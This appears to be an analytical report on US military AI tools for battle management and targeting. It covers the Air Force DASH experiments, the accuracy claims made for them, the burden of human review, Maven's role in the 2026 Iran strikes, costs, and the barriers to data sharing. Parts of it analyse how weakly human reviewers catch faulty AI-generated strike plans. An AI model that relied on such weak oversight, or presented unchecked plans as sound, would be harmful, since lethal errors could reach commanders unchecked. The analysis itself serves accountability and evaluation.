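In 2025 the ABMS team began testing AI on command and control decisions, in a series called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The Air Force had divided command and control into 52 decisions, and each DASH covered one. Programmers had two weeks to write a tool for that decision, with military battle managers beside them to give feedback.

DASH 2, held in Las Vegas in July 2025, focused on matching weapons to targets. Six companies and one military team took part. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) described a simulated air offensive in 45-minute runs. The available forces included Army missile defence batteries, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber weapons. Orders arrived on the battle manager's screen, and the software ranked suitable weapons, often with reasons.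 One airman said the process had taken about 10 minutes without the software.

The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reported that AI software made recommendations in under 10 seconds and produced 30 times as many options as human teams. Two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. The department rated the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance".

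Major General Robert Claude, a senior member of the ABMS team, was more cautious about the same experiment. According to his figures, reported in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the software produced 10 plans in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. But he said the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather.

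The general's statement and the press release can both be accurate, because people make mistakes too. But the Air Force has not published the human error rate in DASH 2, so "on par" could mean that the software and the people both did well or both did poorly.

### 97 per cent of what?

DASH 3, in September 2025, gave participants the harder task of producing whole courses of action, including the supporting aircraft, fuel, timing and routes. The problems ranged from an ordinary airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reported that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". Software took under a minute, and the best tool scored 97%.

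The Air Force judged the plans itself and has not published its criteria or the number of plans it scored. Seven software teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators, but the Air Force has not said how many operators there were, so the 48% could come from only a few crews. The comparison also sets the best of several tools against typical human performance. Comparing best with best or average with average would be fairer, but the average tool's score is not public.

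Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, volunteered several other caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers had deliberately taken the operators beyond their normal training and put them under time pressure. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had to absorb about 20 pages of material beforehand, and people forgot parts of it. The experiment also used unclassified approximations of real weapons data, because approving new software for the classified networks can take months. The company that scored 97% had first cleaned up all the data and converted the written guidance into a form its tool could use. Someone would have to redo that work in wartime whenever the guidance changed.

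The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff introduced airfield closures and delays by hand. The 97% figure therefore does not show that the developers had stopped the software from sending infrared weapons into cloud.

DASH 3 is still good evidence that software can beat tired, hurried people at combining unfamiliar information, but much weaker evidence about how it would compare with an experienced crew using its own systems. It also covered only one of the 13 steps the Air Force counts in developing an executable plan.

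Errors accumulate across the steps. If 13 tools in a row were each right 97% of the time, with independent errors that nobody caught, only about 67% of the finished plans would be free of error. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools in an experiment called MASH. One recommended what to do about a target, another matched weapons to that action, and a third added the supporting forces. A captain quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) said the team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now complete five or six. The captain called the options accurate, but the Air Force was still analysing the data. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* described a later experiment in which software measured every run in real time, but the article gave no accuracy figures.

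### Fifty minutes to check eight seconds' work

To catch faulty plans, Claude said, a human would have to confirm that each one was viable. That would be hard at the volume seen in DASH 2, where software produced 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour, or 300 per problem. About 70% of one vendor's recommendations were valid before its algorithm was corrected, and at that rate about 90 of the 300 would be wrong. A reviewer who spent 10 seconds on each solution would need 50 minutes per problem, for a decision that took people 10 or 16 minutes without software. Checking all 6,000 would take almost 17 hours.

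Better software doesn't shorten the review, because even at 97% validity the reviewer must read all 300 to find the nine that are wrong. Ten seconds is also optimistic for catching an error like the infrared one, since the reviewer must know both the weapon's guidance system and the weather over the target.

Ohlund said the tools ranked their recommendations by the commander's intent and the evolving situation, so an operator could look at the top five in under a minute. If each had an independent 70% chance of being valid, all five would be invalid only about once in 400 times, so a competent reviewer would nearly always find a valid one.

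But the errors were probably not independent. According to Ohlund, a single correction would have raised that vendor's validity from about 70% to more than 90%, so roughly two-thirds of its bad recommendations had the same cause. If the software ignores cloud, it may rank five infrared weapons at the top on a cloudy day. A high rank also doesn't guarantee validity, because a plan can match the commander's intent perfectly and still not work.

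A separate program could filter out any plan that exceeds an aircraft's range or pairs the wrong sensor with the weather. If it removed 90% of the bad plans and none of the good ones, 210 good plans and nine bad ones would remain from the original 300. Reading them would still take over 36 minutes, so the operator would also need the ranking. The nine bad plans would contain errors that nobody had thought to write a rule for, and a reviewer who has just approved 20 sound plans will probably check the next one less carefully.

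Combining the two is the right design, but it means the operator now chooses among a few plans the software has selected, without seeing the rest, rather than confirming that the software's plans are viable. The Army's FIRESTORM went further at Yuma by recommending a single weapon for each target. In both cases, the operator can reject a bad option but is unlikely to notice that a better one is missing.

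It is also doubtful whether the person can recognise a bad option. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH 2, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, and that the software was valuable because it suggested weapons he would not have considered. If he is right on both counts, the software helps most where its reviewer knows least. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Cropsey preferred narrow uses in which people still have "a fairly good intuition" about what the answer should look like, whereas DASH 3 deliberately tested the opposite conditions.

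Ohlund explained that an Air Force battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber attack, and instead will "package the options for the general". The general then chooses from options that software has generated and ranked and a junior officer has checked, perhaps in a minute or two. The general can judge whether the attack is worth the risk, but must largely trust that the plan will work. With pre-approved authorities like those in the 2022 strategy, the general might not make even that judgement at the time of the attack.

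The Air Force could measure how much protection its battle managers provide by adding known bad plans to the ranked lists and counting how many they reject under normal time pressure. If 30% of the top-ranked plans were bad and battle managers caught two-thirds of those without rejecting any good ones, one in eight approved plans would still be bad. If only 3% were bad and they caught the same share, about one in 100 approved plans would be bad. The Air Force has published how often its software's plans are valid, but not how often its battle managers catch the bad ones.

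## Does the joint network work, what does it cost, and what holds it back?

Parts of the joint network work. By 2026 US military headquarters were using Maven Smart System to find targets and match weapons to them, and officials say it helped American forces strike 13,000 targets in Iran. There is far less evidence about how many of those were the right targets, or how well the software would work against an enemy able to cut its links. The Pentagon has no figure for the effort's total cost. Many of the remaining obstacles are rules about who may see which data, and money alone will not remove them.

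### A capability nobody could describe

In February 2024 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced that "the minimum viable capability for CJADC2 is real and ready now". According to *Pentagon achieves ‘minimum viable’ version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (Demarest, 2024), she called it fast and extremely reliable but would not say where it was or what it was for. A minimum viable capability is the smallest version that is useful in practice, so the claim was modest, but outsiders still had no way to check it.

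The capability grew out of the Global Information Dominance Experiments, which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) revived in 2023. About every three months, the office picks a problem and tries to solve it by combining existing data in new ways. GAO reported in April 2025 that 12 experiments had taken place, using live data on the networks that commands use every day. They therefore test data sharing more realistically than a demonstration on a firing range does.

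One of the clearest gains was in logistics. Planners at Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used to collect information from operations and logistics staff separately, then combine it in documents and slides to see whether a plan was feasible. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) connected two large data systems, so planners can now see likely supply problems while still changing the plan.

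### Fifty-five targets and 5,000

Central Command also said that tools from one experiment let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in 24 hours. GAO does not give the number before or after. The claim is about capacity, so it does not show how many targets the command struck.

The XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters that deploys at short notice, told GAO that its targeting team had processed 55 targets a day during an operation. Officials believed that advanced AI could raise this to 5,000 a day, about 90 times as many.

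The forecast has since been reported as an achievement. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, cited a March 2026 Washington Post report that Maven's rate had risen from fewer than 100 targets a day to 5,000. That may be true, but the figure may instead come from multiplying two estimates. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cites an intelligence official who credits computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. Together, these make a fiftyfold increase, which would raise the rate from "fewer than 100" targets a day to roughly 5,000.

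None of these counts measures accuracy. If the error rate stays the same, ten times as many targets means ten times as many wrong ones. People also have less time to check each target. CSIS reports that the corps needed only about 20 people in exercises to match a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war. If those 20 people each worked 12 hours, they could spend more than four hours of labour on each of 55 targets, but less than three minutes on each of 5,000.

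### Maven in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. CSIS reports that US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Cameron Stanley, head of the CDAO, put the total at 13,000 in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That averages about 340 a day.

This is strong evidence that commanders could use the software in a large war, but weaker evidence that Maven was responsible for the results, because nobody has published how many of the targets it found. The White House breakdown in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* includes 1,450 targets in Iran's industrial base. Factories stay in place, so planners could have prepared many of those strikes in advance, whereas JADC2 was originally promised as a way to hit mobile targets. When Al-Monitor (2026) asked about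 Maven's performance in the war, the Pentagon and Palantir, the company that makes it, declined to comment.

The worst known error came on the first day, when a strike on a girls' school in Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, wrote that US officials had confirmed American involvement to several news organisations, and that accounts blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. A shared network can send outdated intelligence to a weapon as quickly as correct intelligence, but Maven's part in the mistake is uncertain because the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

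One strike cannot establish an error rate, and the Pentagon has not published one. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that a military cannot know whether its AI tools are helping unless it assesses the results. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) found no evidence that early military AI in Somalia had reduced civilian harm.

### One company's platform

Maven became central to CJADC2 because it already did much of what the concept called for. It began as Project Maven, a 2017 effort to apply AI to drone video. By 2024 Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources and showed them on a single map. A user can select a target the software has detected, compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result. Stanley said this work previously took eight or nine systems, and people moved detections between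 them by hand.

The number of Maven users grew quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) described a plan for thousands of users at five combatant commands. Maven had about 50,000 users by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, after months of war.

On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven, JADC2's main software, a programme of record, which gave it a formal place in the budget. Officials had spent years insisting that JADC2 itself was not a programme of record. Feinberg also moved oversight of Maven to the CDAO and asked for options, including a possible CJADC2 programme office. These changes should at least make it clearer who is responsible when something goes wrong.

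It also ties the Pentagon more closely to Palantir. Officials from several organisations had already told GAO that they feared "vendor lock" from one contractor's AI software, which the CDAO was using in its experiments. Vendor lock means that a customer cannot change suppliers without heavy cost or rework. GAO did not name the software, but Maven fits the description.

The Pentagon's main remedy is to pay other companies to build applications that run on Maven. This creates competition among applications, but each new one gives the department another reason to keep Maven.

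Such dependence caused difficulties in 2026, when Anthropic, the AI company that supplied Maven's language models, refused to drop contract terms restricting their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, which required contractors to remove its models from their defence work. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, admitted that the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily switch on other models in classified systems. Palantir says its software can work with many models. Replacing Palantir itself would presumably be much harder, since someone would have to reconnect all the data sources and retrain the users.

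### Why nobody can add up the bill

The published figures include requests, enacted sums and contract ceilings. A request is what the Pentagon asks Congress for, and an enacted sum is what Congress approves. A contract ceiling is the most the department may spend under a contract, not a commitment to spend that much. GAO and DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* mostly give requests and spending plans, not enacted sums. The US fiscal year begins on 1 October of the previous calendar year.

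| Item | Period | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJADC2 activities | Fiscal 2025 | Over $1.4 billion | Request |
| ABMS | Up to January 2023 | Nearly $600 million | Allocation |
| NGC2 | Fiscal 2026 | About $3.3 billion | Request |
| NGC2 | Fiscal 2027 | Nearly $4 billion | Request |
| Mission Command Applications | Fiscal 2025 | Over $103 million | Planned spending |
| Mission Command Applications | Fiscal 2026 | Over $240 million | Planned spending |
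| Mission Command Applications | Fiscal 2027 | Over $2 billion | Request |
| Palantir's Maven contract | 2024 to 2029 | $480 million, later raised to nearly $1.3 billion | Contract ceiling |

Published figures for ABMS in fiscal 2026 and 2027 conflict, so the older allocation is the safer one to use.

The Mission Command Applications budget line pays for Maven licences, engineering support and cloud computing. The 2027 request is about 19 times the 2025 figure, and the Pentagon plans to ask for more than $1.9 billion in each of the following four years. Over $1.5 billion of the 2027 money would expand access to Maven. That one-year sum exceeds the ceiling on Palantir's contract through 2029, so the Pentagon would presumably need a larger contract.

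The figures in the table can't be added up to get the total cost of CJADC2. The Mission Command Applications line pays for Maven's contract, so the two overlap. The services also fund their own systems, and GAO found that the Pentagon had struggled to define which investments count as CJADC2. For example, about nine-tenths of NGC2's 2026 request was for the transport and infrastructure layers. The Army would need many of those radios, satellite links and computers even if it never shared data with the Navy.

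The official budget summary also does not clearly separate CJADC2 spending from other AI spending. The Department of War's *Overview* (2026) lists $58.5 billion for "Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control" in one chapter, but describes the same sum as investment in AI in another. About $46 billion of it is for government-owned AI computing. The *Overview* explicitly links only $2.3 billion to delivering CJADC2. That money is for Maven and the Joint Fires Network, a system that began in Indo-Pacific Command and coordinates long-range strikes.

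Even NGC2, which is much easier to define, had no lifetime cost estimate when GAO reviewed it in 2026. The Army tentatively aims to equip 11 divisions and four corps with it by the end of fiscal 2032. The first division's equipment, software and licences cost over $1 billion, and officials expect armoured divisions to cost more than airborne ones.

The schedule also looks tight. The Army expects to have fielded at least some equipment to four of the 15 units by the end of fiscal 2027, and officials based their yearly costs on fielding two units at a time. At that rate, the Army would be one unit short at the end of 2032. The Pentagon replied that it now has a schedule by unit and year and is checking a cost estimate, according to DefenseScoop's *GAO warns information gaps could hinder Army’s battlefield network modernization plans*. Its projections assume that NGC2 "remains fully resourced".

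### Why the data does not move

The most familiar obstacle is that the services bought systems that were never meant to work together. Each service wrote its own requirements, and contractors supplied their own closed designs. GAO wrote that controlling a contested battlespace would require linking hundreds of critical systems. Linking each of 300 systems directly to every other would take 44,850 links, but with a common standard it would take only 300 adapters, one for each system.

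The adapters depend on application programming interfaces (APIs), standard access points that let one program request data from another. When a contractor owns the interface, the government may be unable to connect other software or make updates. CDAO officials told GAO that they had worked successfully with CJADC2 vendors to improve this. The office has given up on a single data store for the whole department and now tries to connect data where it is already stored.

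Classification is harder to solve with engineering. Command data often reveals where forces are or how the United States learned something, so officials restrict it heavily. GAO cites a secret database that is critical to cooperation among Australia, Britain and the United States. It is labeled NOFORN, meaning no foreigner may see it, including the Australians and the British. Officials find such labels difficult to remove even when sharing would clearly serve American interests. The military departments' authority to classify data does not let them move it between classification levels, which officials blamed for some of the longest delays.

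The services also have little reason to put joint needs first, and when money is short, they tend to fund their own equipment. The combatant commands have responded by building or buying their own data-sharing systems, and several could not explain to GAO how their work contributed to CJADC2. Intelligence agencies also use different data standards and often do not share their data with the wider department.

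American permission may not be enough to connect allies to a shared network. Even if the United States has agreements to share data with both Australia and Japan, it cannot put them on the same network unless they also have an agreement with each other. The United States and four allies make ten pairs of countries, and six of those pairs include only allies, who would have to reach those agreements themselves.

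For now, the Pentagon mostly uses separate networks for different partners. The planned replacement, the Secret and Below Releasable Environment (SABRE), would attach protection to each piece of data, so that one network could show each ally only what it is allowed to see. The DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of a Line of Effort in the DoD's Implementation* (2025) found that the Air Force had not defined what SABRE's first usable release must do. The department also lacked standards for the data labels that software needs to determine what to hide. In March 2025, the department approved a method for assessing the risks of such networks, which closed one recommendation. Officials agreed to the other recommendations, but these were still open when the evaluation appeared that July.

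GAO made three recommendations in 2025. The Pentagon partly accepted the one on the framework for investment and fully accepted the other two, which were to share lessons from experiments across the department and to identify and address the main obstacles. GAO still listed all three as open in July 2026. The one about obstacles may be the most difficult, because CJADC2's leaders told the auditors that several of the obstacles were outside their authority, and officials did not know of anyone else working on them.

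### The wrong war?

Even if the Pentagon removed all these obstacles, it might still have built the wrong network. In Breaking Defense's *JADC2 May Be Built To Fight The Wrong War* (2021), Bryan Clark and Dan Patt of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, argued that a network for delivering massed strikes suits a large, intense war that China may never start. China was gaining territory and influence in steps too small to justify such a war. If Chinese coast guard ships block a supply boat, for example, getting data from a satellite to a howitzer in 20 seconds is of little use.

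In *The Pentagon should focus JADC2 on warfighters, not service equities*, Clark and Patt (2022) proposed a smaller effort built around the problems of particular commanders and the forces they would actually have. They wanted software that gives commanders more options and an opponent more possibilities to prepare for. Other writers at the Hudson Institute thought JADC2 was the best way to deter China but also wanted the work to start with units in the field, because they doubted that the top-down approach would produce results this decade.

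The argument is stronger against the emphasis on strikes than against sharing data, since a common picture would also help a commander follow those coast guard ships. The war in Iran, though a very different conflict, gives the criticism of strikes some support. By July the head of Central Command had reportedly told Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces and shipping in November. Finding targets faster could not have solved that problem. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory".

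### When the links fail

Clark and Patt also doubted that a network covering a whole theatre of war would survive an enemy able to attack its radio links. They preferred command arrangements that adapt to whatever communications are available. An earlier commentary in Breaking Defense likewise criticized "unrealistic communication demands" in a conflict with China or Russia.

The 2022 strategy relies on mission command, which lets subordinates who know their commander's intent carry on when they lose contact. In the Army's trials, a squadron that lost its link to the division's cloud kept working on its own.

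Mission command is a good answer to the fear that units would be helpless without the network, but it does less for the joint kill chain. A missile battery that loses its link may know that it should stop enemy ships, but it cannot see the ship that a Navy aircraft has just found. It can use its own sensors or fire at an old position that the ship may have left. Mission command lets the battery keep fighting, but the battery loses the advantage that JADC2 was supposed to add until some link returns.

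The 2027 budget includes $60 million for a browser-based command centre to supplement Maven for users with poor connections. That is about 4% of the money for expanding access to Maven, although the Army is spending far more on sturdier communications through NGC2.

The cancelled Joint Tactical Radio System, which was meant to replace the services' incompatible radios, is a warning because the Pentagon committed to a common design before engineers understood how hard mobile networks would be to build. The Army has been more careful with NGC2. It plans to use as many as 23 kinds of hardware, can change the mix after tests, and is keeping its call for new commercial technology open for two years.

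Maven is closer to the radio programme in that the Pentagon is again settling on a common product. The choice is better justified this time because Maven already works for many people. But the radio programme failed on mobile networks, and the Pentagon has published little about how Maven performs when its users are moving and someone is jamming them.
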